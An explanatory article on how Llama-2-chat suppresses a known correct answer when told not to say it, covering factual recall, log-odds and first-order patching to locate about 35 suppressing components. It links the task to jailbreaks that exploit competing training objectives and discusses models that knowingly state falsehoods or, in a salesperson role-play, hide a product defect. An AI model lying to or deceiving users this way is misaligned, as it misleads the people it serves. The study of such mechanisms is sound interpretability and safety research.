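# How chat models withhold a known fact when told to, and where in the network the suppression happens

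## How a chat model recalls a fact and picks its next word

Chat models are language models trained further to follow instructions in conversation. They can obey an instruction never to say a particular word, often even when that word is the correct answer to a question. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a simple case of this in Llama-2-chat, a family of open models from Meta. They told the model to answer truthfully with a single word, forbade the word "California", and gave it the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" to complete. On such prompts the model often gives a wrong answer, even though it can recall the correct one. When the forbidden word is "floor" instead, the version with 7 billion parameters answers "California" with 96.3% probability.

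The network contains the fact, but a few words of instruction can keep it out of the answer. To understand how, we need to know roughly what the network computes between the prompt and the answer. Most of the background below comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of those internal computations.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

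$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

As an invented example, suppose only three answers to the bridge question matter, with logits of 6 for "California", 2 for "Nevada" and 1 for "Oregon". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. Subtracting 7 from the logit of "California" alone changes the probabilities to about 3.5%, 71% and 26%, and the model answers "Nevada". The probability of "Nevada" rises even though its logit stays the same, because the probabilities must add up to one and "California" now has a much smaller share.

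When Llama-2-chat is forbidden to give the correct answer, it tends to give its next-ranked candidate that isn't a variant of the forbidden word. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers under such a ban with its ranking of answers when some other word is forbidden. If that ranking starts "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT", "Tennis", then a ban on "Football" reliably produces "Tennis". We would expect this if the instruction mostly works by pushing the correct answer down.

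### The residual stream

Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7b), and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and add their results back, so at any depth it is just the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

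$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers say "feed-forward network").

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. Wang and colleagues write the prediction as

$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{Softmax}\Big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\Big)$$

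Each $r_i$ is what one component of the network adds at that last position. LayerNorm rescales the total to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit of "California" measures how strongly the rescaled total points in the direction of the "California" row. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the sum has 1,057 terms: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLP layers.

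Because a logit is the sum of 1,057 contributions, some can raise the logit for "California" while others lower it. Researchers can therefore investigate where in the network the suppression happens by looking for the contributions that lower it. The contributions are not strictly additive, because the size of the rescaling depends on all the components at once, but they are close enough for this approach to be useful.

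The last position in a chat prompt holds a marker that closes the user's turn. The marker's embedding contains no information about bridges or forbidden words, so the model has to move both kinds of information there from earlier in the prompt.

### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another, and each head's operation has two parts.

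The query-key part determines where the head looks. The head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. A softmax turns the comparisons into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The second part determines what the head writes. It multiplies the vectors at the positions it attends to by a fixed matrix, $W_O W_V$, and adds up the results according to the weights. Leaving out normalisation, the output at position $i$ is

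$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Researchers call the fixed matrix the OV circuit, for "output-value". Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what it reads there and how it writes that information.

Because of this separation, two heads can both attend from the last position to the forbidden word "California" in the instructions and have opposite effects. One head's OV circuit turns the vector for "California" into an output that makes the model more likely to say the word, which is useful when a text repeats itself, while the other's turns the same vector into an output that makes the model less likely to say it. The two heads would have identical attention plots, so attention weights alone can't show which heads suppress the word.

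Elhage and colleagues developed this description using toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they reported much less success with MLPs. Their algebra for attention heads carries over to larger models. They also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information from the residual stream by writing its negative, the kind of operation that could suppress a word.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream there by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common interpretation is that the layer acts as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second writes out what the layer has stored for those patterns.

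### Reading the network partway through

Researchers can apply the last step of the prediction formula at an earlier layer. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream from a middle layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce word probabilities as if the network had ended there. The result is an approximation. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. A readable word also does not prove that the model uses it, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs its lens readings with interventions on the same vectors.

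A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. For example, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the prompt. Probes need labelled examples, and they can pick up information that doesn't affect what the model does next.

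A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large set. People can interpret many of these features. The autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. Wang and colleagues left sparse autoencoders to future work, and their results concern whole attention heads and MLP layers.

### How the fact reaches the last position

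The account of factual recall that Wang and colleagues started from rests on two earlier studies, both of older models without chat training.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the first, normal run, the model predicts "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model tends to no longer predict "Seattle". The third run adds the same noise but restores one internal vector from the normal run, to measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

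Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. When the researchers restored only MLP outputs at that token, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the subject's last token. To support this, they showed that editing a single MLP layer could overwrite a fact.

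In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) then asked how the retrieved fact reaches the end of the sentence. They took about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J that the model completed correctly, and switched off parts of the computation to see which ones the correct answer depended on. They found that the process has three steps.

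First, the early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector on its last token, which encodes many associations by the upper layers. Read through the logit lens, the vector for "Iron Man" gives "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" among its top words. In the intermediate and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also occur in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the associations would probably include "California", along with many others.

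Second, the relation, the part of the prompt that specifies which fact is wanted (here "is in the state of"), reaches the last position. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to these words, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. The last position needed the relation in earlier layers than it needed the subject.

In the third step, attention heads in later layers extract the attribute. The last position, which now carries the relation, attends to the enriched subject and picks out the association that fits. Blocking attention to the subject here lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top word. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject vector that the heads were reading, so the heads do select among the subject's associations.

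Geva and colleagues found no such extraction by attention in about a third of the prompts. They also note that reading vectors as words is least reliable in early layers, and that information can move between positions before the layers they blocked.

### What later work has changed

As an outline the three steps have mostly survived, but several of the details now look different.

How much a model relies on MLP layers or attention to recall facts varies with the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated both kinds of experiment on 17 models. GPT models and most of the Llama models depended on early MLP layers, as earlier studies had found. Qwen models also depended heavily on early attention layers. Attention played only a small role in one of the three tests on Qwen, but the researchers attribute this to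 the test, since information can get around a blocked attention layer by other routes. Llama-2 was not tested, though its relatives mostly fit the earlier findings.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did include Llama-2 7B, and they describe the last step differently. For "The capital of France is", some heads carry "France" to the last position, and a deep MLP layer there converts it into "Paris". In GPT-2 small, which they studied in most detail, one of the heads also does part of the conversion, so the two descriptions are compatible. They also found that the final layer dampens correct predictions in every model they tested, apparently to guard against overconfidence. A component that lowers the correct answer's score may therefore do so whether or not the prompt forbids that answer.

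*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) offers an explanation for the runner-up answers. It treats recall as a sum of separate contributions, some of which don't depend on the subject. The paper's "relation heads" attend to words like "is in the state of" and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, whatever the sentence is about. On the bridge prompt, these heads would raise the scores of state names in general, so a plausible wrong state would already be near the top if "California" were removed.

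The idea that a fact sits in one particular place has needed the most revision. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, searching for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject before the model could answer. On average, this processing was complete after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. No single layer was enough. The required layers were often not consecutive, and in just over 80% of cases the search found a second, deeper set that also worked. The researchers call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They are less sure whether a model ever uses the backup sets without intervention.

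Enrichment still shows up in current models. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measures MLP layers writing subject-specific attributes at the subject's last token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama model, the effect is largest in the final layer, which seems to conflict with the answer being ready by layer 5. The two measurements probably capture different things. Hochman and colleagues tested when later components can first use the information, whereas a reading through the unembedding matrix shows when the information lines up with output words.

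If "California" can reach the last position by several routes, an instruction that blocked only one of them might do little to withhold the fact. Lowering the word's logit at the last position would work whichever route the word had taken.

### Measuring a push in log-odds

To say how hard a component pushes a word down, researchers need a scale, and probability is an awkward one. Going from 99% to 99.9999% is a change of less than one percentage point, yet the word's logit has to rise by 9.2 to produce it. The logarithm of the probability does better near zero but barely moves near one. Wang and colleagues therefore use log-odds, which was not a standard choice in interpretability work:

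$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An event with 99% probability has odds of 99 to 1, and the base-10 logarithm of 99 is about 2. At 99.9999%, the odds are 999,999 to 1 and the logarithm is about 6, which is about 4 units higher.

| Change in probability | Percentage points | Change in log-probability (base 10) | Change in log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | +1.0 | +0.009 | +0.017 |
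| 99% to 99.9999% | +1.0 | +0.004 | +4.0 |
| 1% to 0.0001% | −1.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Log-odds are also useful because the effects of separate components roughly add up on this scale, which they would not do in percentage points. They add up because, when one word's logit changes and all the others stay the same, the word's log-odds (in natural logarithms) change by exactly the same amount. In the invented example above, subtracting 7 from the logit of "California" moved its log-odds from about 3.7 to −3.3.

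In Llama-2-7b-chat, forbidding the correct answer instead of some other word lowers that answer's log-odds by about 3 base-10 units on average, cutting the odds more than a thousandfold. On the bridge prompt, a thousandfold cut would lower the probability of "California" from 96.3% to about 2.5%.

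## The forbidden fact task and what counts as withholding a known answer

The thousandfold cut comes from a test that Wang and colleagues call the forbidden fact task. A model must complete a factual sentence truthfully, but it may not say one named word. The researchers wanted to study how a network handles conflicting demands.

They took that problem from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to avoid. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) pointed out that developers train chat models to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that these objectives can conflict. Some jailbreaks work by forcing the model to choose between them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still cites competing objectives as one of two ways safety training fails, although its own experiments test the other,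 in which the training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for misinformation, which a helpful model would fulfill and a harmless one would decline. They replaced helpfulness and harmlessness with truthfulness and obedience so that they could score the conflict easily. Earlier work had covered how models recall facts, so they could focus on obedience.

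This simplification makes the task less like the conflict Wei and colleagues describe. In their account, the conflicting objectives come from training, and one of them is always safety training, whereas in the forbidden fact task both demands appear in the same few lines of prompt and neither has much to do with safety. A network might use different mechanisms to avoid a word and to refuse a dangerous request.

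### The prompt and its control

Each prompt begins with a system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It tells the model it is an obedient assistant who replies with a single word and no punctuation. It continues "You answer truthfully" and ends with the ban: "However, you are not allowed to say the forbidden word California." The user's turn contains only the unfinished sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge.

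This is a competing prompt, because the forbidden word is the correct answer and the model can't give it without breaking the instruction. A non-competing prompt has the same wording but forbids some other word. If it forbids "floor", the model can answer "California" and still follow the instruction.

The two prompts differ in a single word, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing a prompt that has a ban with one that doesn't. The extra text, and the mention of forbidden words, should have about the same effect in both.

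The prompt's wording favours obedience. Its first sentence describes the assistant as obedient, and the ban comes last, after a "However". A prompt that stressed honesty might produce weaker suppression, so the effect sizes below may not hold for other wordings.

The task also needs a model that follows instructions well. Wang and colleagues first tried GPT-2 XL, which they had trained further on example instructions, but couldn't get reliable results. They switched to Llama-2-7b-chat because it performed the task reliably, had public weights and took fairly little compute to run.

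### The dataset and its two filters

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues compiled to test whether they had successfully edited a fact in a model. Each of its 21,919 records contains a subject, a relation, the true answer and a false answer drawn from the other answers to the same relation. One of the dataset's sentence templates puts an athlete's name, such as LeBron James, before "plays the sport of".

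Wang and colleagues used these records to build 2,634 prompts, each with three possible forbidden words. The competing word is the correct answer, the relevant word is a wrong answer that would fit the sentence, and the irrelevant word is unrelated to it. For the bridge, these might be "California", "Nevada" and "floor".

The relevant word is a stricter control than the irrelevant one because a ban on "Nevada", like a ban on "California", puts the name of a state into the instructions. If banning "Nevada" also made "California" less likely, part of the drop seen when "California" is banned would come from the mention of any forbidden state.

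Wang and colleagues kept only prompts that passed two filters. Let $p_{nc}$ be the probability of the correct answer on the non-competing prompt, and $p_c$ its probability on the competing prompt. The filters require

$$p_{nc} > 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p_{nc}/(1-p_{nc})}{p_c/(1-p_c)} \ge 100$$

The model must be more likely than not to answer correctly when the prompt forbids another word, and forbidding the correct answer must reduce the odds of that answer at least a hundredfold. In both cases, the probability of a correct answer includes only the answer itself and its upper- and lower-case variants.

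### How large the effect is

The mean drop in base-10 log-odds was 3.055 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.26 for the one with 13 billion and 3.78 for the one with 70 billion. On average, the odds fell by factors of about 1,135, 18,200 and 6,000. These averages are geometric means, because the drops were averaged on a log scale, so a few prompts with enormous drops can't dominate them.

How much a given cut matters depends on where the probability started:

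| Cut in the odds | From 50% | From 90% | From 99% | From 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (the filter's minimum) | 1.0% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 90.9% |
| 1,135-fold (7b average) | 0.09% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 46.8% |
| 6,000-fold (70b average) | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.6% | 14.2% |
| 18,200-fold (13b average) | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The averages appear to describe the prompts that remained after filtering. Wang and colleagues plot the probability of a correct answer on competing prompts against the probability on non-competing ones, and they say the plot is cut off at the sides because of the filtering.

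If so, the second filter raises the averages. Every prompt that passed has a drop of at least 2 units, so no average could be below 2, however the model behaved on the facts that the filter removed. The average for the 7b model is only about one unit above that minimum. It measures the strength of suppression on prompts where suppression is already known to be strong, not how strongly Llama-2 suppresses forbidden answers in general or how often the instruction works.

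The filter was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, which was to find the parts of the network that push the answer down, because a prompt on which nothing pushes it down can't help with that. But the thousandfold figure doesn't measure how reliably the model obeys.

Even on prompts that passed the filter, the model can still give the forbidden answer. If a model initially gives "California" a 99.9% probability, cutting the odds by a factor of 100 still leaves a probability of about 91%. The average cut for the 7b model would leave it a little under 50%.

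The effect is largest in the middle-sized model, so it doesn't simply grow with size. Comparisons between the models also need some caution because whether a prompt passes depends on each model's response, so the three averages may not cover the same facts.

### Where the wrong answer comes from

A model forbidden to say "Football" says "Tennis", its next-ranked candidate that isn't a variant of the forbidden word. This pattern doesn't require the model to select a false answer in response to the ban, because "Tennis" already ranked next.

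The model also dropped "Futbol" and "FOOT", which had both ranked above "Tennis". The scoring would have counted either one as successfully avoiding "Football". A model that avoided only the exact string could have answered "Futbol", the next word in its ranking. The suppression therefore covers something closer to the meaning of the word.

This could happen because the model interprets the ban sensibly. It could also be a by-product of geometry. If variants of a word have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, a push against one is also a push against the others. We can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right.

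A replacement from further down the ranking can still reveal a lot. In the researchers' own copy of the 7b model, the second-ranked answer to the bridge prompt is "San Francisco". It isn't a state, but anyone who knows a little geography could work out the forbidden answer from it.

Something similar may happen in longer text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told not to mention self-harm often turned to crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. The parallel is loose, since a model with safety training might well raise those subjects even without the ban. In the forbidden fact task, by contrast, the non-competing prompt shows the ranking before the answer dropped out.

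### What counts as withholding

A wrong answer to a competing prompt doesn't prove that the model held anything back. To say that it withheld a known answer, we need three things to be true:

1. The model can give the answer, and reliably does so when the prompt doesn't forbid it.
2. It doesn't give the answer.
3. The instruction not to give the answer makes the difference. If the same instruction had forbidden something else, the model would have answered.

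The two filters cover the first and third of these reasonably well. They don't ensure the second, as the 91% example shows, so someone still has to read the model's answers.

Ignorance is the simplest case to rule out. A model that never learned where the bridge is might also answer "Nevada", and its reply would look the same as a withheld answer. The non-competing prompt separates the two cases, because the ignorant model still doesn't say "California".

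Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a strict test of whether a model knows a fact. They had each model answer a question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. They counted the fact as known only if all six answers were right, and as unknown only if all six were wrong. A 50% threshold is much looser, since it counts a fact as known even if the model would get it wrong almost half the time.

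Even a confident correct answer may not come from knowledge of the fact. A model can complete "The mother tongue of Annick Alane is" without knowing anything about the French actress, because her name looks French. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies of recall relied on. They judged that 510 of the completions probably depend on such cues. They also found 365 prompts with subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact.

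Llama 2 guesses this way too. Saynova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B sentences about people with invented names, whom it can't have read about, and it produced thousands of answers that stayed stable when they rephrased the sentence. Since Wang and colleagues drew on CounterFact as well, some of their "known" facts are probably good guesses.

I don't think this undermines the study of suppression, because an educated guess gives the instruction something to suppress just as a memory does.

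Whether a model recalls an answer, guesses it or bases it on cues matters for tracing the answer's route through the network. In Saynova and colleagues' experiments, guesses and answers based on cues depended heavily on late MLP layers at the last position, while exact recall depended on middle MLP layers, as Meng and colleagues had found. An average over all the prompts may therefore mix answers that reached the last position in different ways.

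Models also make mistakes on facts they know when nothing instructs them to withhold the answer. Simhi and colleagues identified facts that a model got right six times out of six, then asked again with a different prompt. The models gave wrong answers in 4% to 24% of cases. The error rate was highest when the prompt contained other wrong answers, but errors also appeared when the new prompt only asked for factual and precise answers. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

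In the Greenland case, a change in the prompt stops the model from giving an answer it can otherwise give. This isn't withholding, because no instruction ruled out the polar bear. Comparing a competing prompt with one that bans another word helps researchers tell the two apart. If they used a prompt with no ban for the comparison, they might count some of these slips as obedience.

Refusal, on the other hand, meets the definition. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) considers a user who asks for the capital of France and tells the model not to use the word "Paris". If the model replies that it can't answer under that restriction, it has withheld the answer without saying anything false. The one-word format of the forbidden fact task, however, nearly always leads to a wrong answer.

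Another acceptable reply mentioned in the same paper is "the city on the Seine", which gives the answer without using the word, so it isn't withholding. The party game Taboo depends on the same distinction, since a player must get others to guess a target word without using certain related words.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models write clues for 194 Italian Taboo cards. With the forbidden words listed in the prompt, Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91.2% of cards, and gpt-oss-20b did so on 97.4% when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% when it didn't. Without the list, Gemma's descriptions complied only 34.0% of the time, so the instruction clearly worked. But each clue was meant to convey the target, so a high score for avoiding words doesn't show whether a model can withhold an answer.

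Role-play is harder to classify. Suppose the model is prompted to speak as a character who believes that the bridge is in Oregon. The model could say "California", but it says "Oregon" because of the prompt. The definition excludes this case only because it requires an instruction not to give the answer. "Oregon" is a correct reply for the character, and the prompt contains no forbidden word to swap for another.

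*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) includes a less innocent role, a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. The prompt needn't name any fact to withhold, but the goal gives the model a reason to withhold some. If the model hides a defect, it has worked out for itself what to hide. This is arguably more worrying than obeying a ban, and it's also harder to trace because the prompt contains no forbidden word whose influence researchers can follow.

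Whether a withheld answer is also a lie depends on the definition of lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) leave out intention and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false.

One of their tests for belief closely resembles the non-competing prompt. They take a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, make the smallest change that removes the pressure, and check whether the model then says the opposite with high probability. By this test, a model that answers "Nevada" when forbidden to say "California", and "California" when forbidden to say "floor", has knowingly stated a falsehood.

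The intention that *The MASK Benchmark* requires is much harder to find, because whoever wrote the ban knows that the correct answer is forbidden and has no reason to trust the reply. A separate user who never saw the system message could be misled, which raises the question of concealment. Withholding and lying overlap only partly. A refusal withholds the answer without a lie, and a model that lies with no instruction to hold anything back is not withholding in this sense.

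### Truthfulness without a permitted truth

The definition doesn't remove a conflict in the task's instructions. The system message tells the model to answer truthfully but forbids the only true answer. The one-word limit leaves no room to explain the conflict, and an empty reply would also break the rule.

The model could arguably obey without making a false claim about the bridge by answering with a single word such as "Forbidden". But "Forbidden" is an odd word to follow "is in the state of", so it presumably ranks far below the names of places. If the instruction works mainly by making the correct answer less likely, the model will output a word that already ranked high, which will rarely be a non-answer.

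The prompt can be read in two ways, and the model's wrong answer is the same under both. On one reading, "However" introduces an exception, so the model should be truthful except where the ban prevents it. A false answer then roughly follows the instructions and is weak evidence about the model's honesty. On a stricter reading, the model must still be truthful, and it has broken that requirement to satisfy the ban.

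Allowing the reply "pass" would help show why the model gives false answers. If it then passed, its false answers in the original task would seem to result from the format. If it still answered "Tennis" despite having an honest alternative, that would be stronger evidence that it gives truthfulness little weight.

The ambiguity matters less in the search for a mechanism, because the model should avoid saying "California" under either reading. Wang and colleagues set out to trace the fall in that word's odds through the network.

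## How to find the components that push the answer down

Wang and colleagues used a method they call first-order patching to find which of the 1,057 components push "California" down. They took one component's output from a run in which the model suppresses the answer, inserted it into a run in which the model answers freely, and measured how far the answer's log-odds fell.

### First-order patching

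For the bridge prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the non-competing prompt, which forbids "floor", and save the vector that each component adds to the residual stream at the last position.
2. Run the model on the competing prompt, which forbids "California", and save the same vectors.
3. Return to the vectors from the non-competing run. Replace one component's vector with its counterpart from the competing run, and keep the other 1,056 as they were.
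4. Add up the vectors, apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix, and compute the log-odds of "California".
5. Subtract the log-odds of "California" in the unpatched non-competing run.

The component's score is the average of this difference over all the pairs of prompts:

$$\text{score}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{LO}_a\Big(r_i(p_c) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(p_{nc})\Big) - \mathrm{LO}_a\Big(\sum_j r_j(p_{nc})\Big)\right]$$

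Here $p_c$ and $p_{nc}$ are the competing and non-competing prompts, and $r_i(p)$ is the vector that component $i$ adds on prompt $p$. The function $\mathrm{LO}_a$ turns a summed vector into the log-odds of the correct answer $a$. A negative score means the component lowers the answer's log-odds when the prompt forbids that answer.

The method is "first-order" because it ignores how changing one component affects the others. In the real network, changing a head in layer 18 also changes the inputs to later layers, and so their outputs. Step 3 keeps those outputs at their saved values, so the score measures only a component's direct effect on the next word.

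This makes the method cheap. The model runs twice for each pair of prompts, and the rest is arithmetic on saved vectors.

### A toy example

The log-odds of a word, in natural logarithms (or nats), equal its own logit minus a term that combines all the other logits:

$$\text{log-odds}(a) = x_a - \ln \sum_{j \neq a} e^{x_j}$$

Suppose one head contributes +1 to the logit for "California" on the non-competing prompt and everything else contributes +5, which gives a logit of 6. If the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' logits is 2, the log-odds are 4 nats, or a probability of 98.2%. On the competing prompt, the same head contributes −3. Patching that output into the non-competing run lowers the logit to 2 and the log-odds to 0, so the probability falls to 50%. The head's score on this pair is −4, the change in its contribution.

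Wang and colleagues prove that the two changes match whenever the other logits stay the same, because then only the first term of the equation changes.

Real components don't quite meet the condition, because each one writes a whole vector that shifts the logits of many words at once, and LayerNorm then rescales the total. Step 4 therefore recomputes the log-odds from the full sum.

The final normalisation's rescaling can by itself offset part of the effect of removing a head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows this for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, where no other component could have compensated. *Semantic Gravity Wells* makes the common simplification of treating the normalisation as fixed when it attributes a logit to components, whereas first-order patching includes the rescaling in its score.

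### The score as a piece of evidence

Wang and colleagues also give the score a Bayesian reading. Suppose you think an event will happen with probability $p$, and you then hear some news. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of hearing that news if the event will happen, and $\beta$ the chance if it won't. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new log-odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The last term is the log Bayes factor, and the log Bayes factors of independent pieces of news add up. In the toy example, the odds of "California" fell from about 55:1 to 1:1. A piece of news would have the same effect if it were about 55 times more likely when the answer isn't "California" than when it is.

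On this reading, each component's output is one piece of evidence about the next word. Its score is the average log Bayes factor from replacing its output when the prompt forbids a wrong answer with its output when the prompt forbids the right one. Wang and colleagues ignored indirect effects partly to make this reading more valid, because components that influence one another don't provide independent evidence.

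In practice, the scores' usefulness depends on whether they add together, which they do only roughly. They can be useful even if Llama-2 does nothing like Bayesian inference.

### Thirty-five components out of 1,057

After scoring all the components, Wang and colleagues sorted them from most to least suppressive and patched them cumulatively, first the top component, then the top two together, and so on. Patching all 1,057 replaces the entire sum, so it reproduces the competing run exactly and gives the full average drop of 3.055 base-10 units, or about 7 nats.

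The top 35 components were enough to match that drop. They include 28 attention heads (2.7% of all heads) and 7 MLP layers (22% of all MLP layers). The 22% figure is less striking than it looks, because each MLP layer counts as a single component even though it combines thousands of neurons.

The suppression is large mostly because many modest effects compound. If the 35 components contributed equally, each would lower the log-odds by about 0.2 nats, which cuts the odds by 18%, and 35 such cuts would reduce the odds about a thousandfold. Their actual contributions are unequal. In an earlier write-up for a university class, Wang and colleagues estimated that the top 15 components produce about 80% of the effect.

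The class write-up and the abstract that Wang and colleagues submitted to a workshop both put the number of components needed at 41, which the later paper revised to 35. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the class write-up describes adding up the components' individual scores, whereas the paper patched the components all at once. Components have a larger effect together than the sum of their individual scores, so a count based on adding scores would need more of them to reach the same total.

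Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two larger models. The layer and head counts in the table are those of the Llama-2 architecture, and the totals follow from them.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total components | Needed for full effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 32 | 32 | 1,057 | 35 | 3.3% |
| 13b | 40 | 40 | 1,641 | 36 | 2.2% |
| 70b | 80 | 64 | 5,201 | 34 | 0.7% |

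The class write-up gives the 70b model 10,570 components, which looks like a mistake. That is exactly ten times the figure for the 7b model, as if components grew in proportion to parameters. But much of the growth in parameters comes from wider layers, which don't add components. The correct total is 5,201, made up of 80 × 64 heads, 80 MLP layers, and the embedding.

Even with the corrected totals, the number of components needed hardly changes while the total number grows almost fivefold. The class write-up suggests that larger models use their extra components for new abilities instead of enlarging the mechanisms they already have. That's plausible, but three models from one family are weak evidence. What counts as one component also changes with model size, because an MLP layer in the 70b model is much larger than one in the 7b model.

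### What "enough" means

According to the paper's abstract, around 35 components are enough to "reliably implement" the full suppression, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that they match the full effect on average.

The result for the top 35 components is an average, so they might fall short on some prompts and overshoot on others. The ranking is also an average, so a head that strongly suppresses only the names of sports could matter a great deal for "Football" and still rank low across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues also appear to have ranked the components and tested the top 35 on the same prompts, although any bias from this is probably small with a dataset this large.

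A more serious problem is that some components make the correct answer more likely when the prompt forbids it. These components come last because the ranking runs from most to least suppressive, and the cumulative effect drops sharply once they are included. Just before that point, the patched model suppresses the answer more strongly than it does on a real competing prompt.

Because some components oppose the suppression, the full set that pushes the answer down must be larger than 35, which is only the number of components needed to match the *net* effect. Suppose, to invent some figures, that all the suppressing components together contribute −10 nats and all the opposing ones +3, for a net effect of −7. The count stops when the strongest suppressors reach −7. It leaves out the remaining suppressors, worth another −3, which the opposing components cancel in the real network.

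An analysis can seem to recover all of a model's performance when it has found only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe this as an unsolved problem for the field in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

Wang and colleagues call the opposing parts "Waluigi components", after a conjecture that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. The ranking doesn't show whether these components specifically counteract the instruction or only keep probabilities from becoming extreme, like the final-layer dampening that Lv and colleagues found. In the second case, they would raise the probability of a heavily suppressed word slightly, perhaps from 0.001% to 0.1%.

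### More than the sum of their parts

Wang and colleagues patched components simultaneously and compared the effect with the sum of their individual scores. The two agree closely for small numbers of components, but the joint effect is larger than the sum when more are patched. The agreement is better in the 13b and 70b models.

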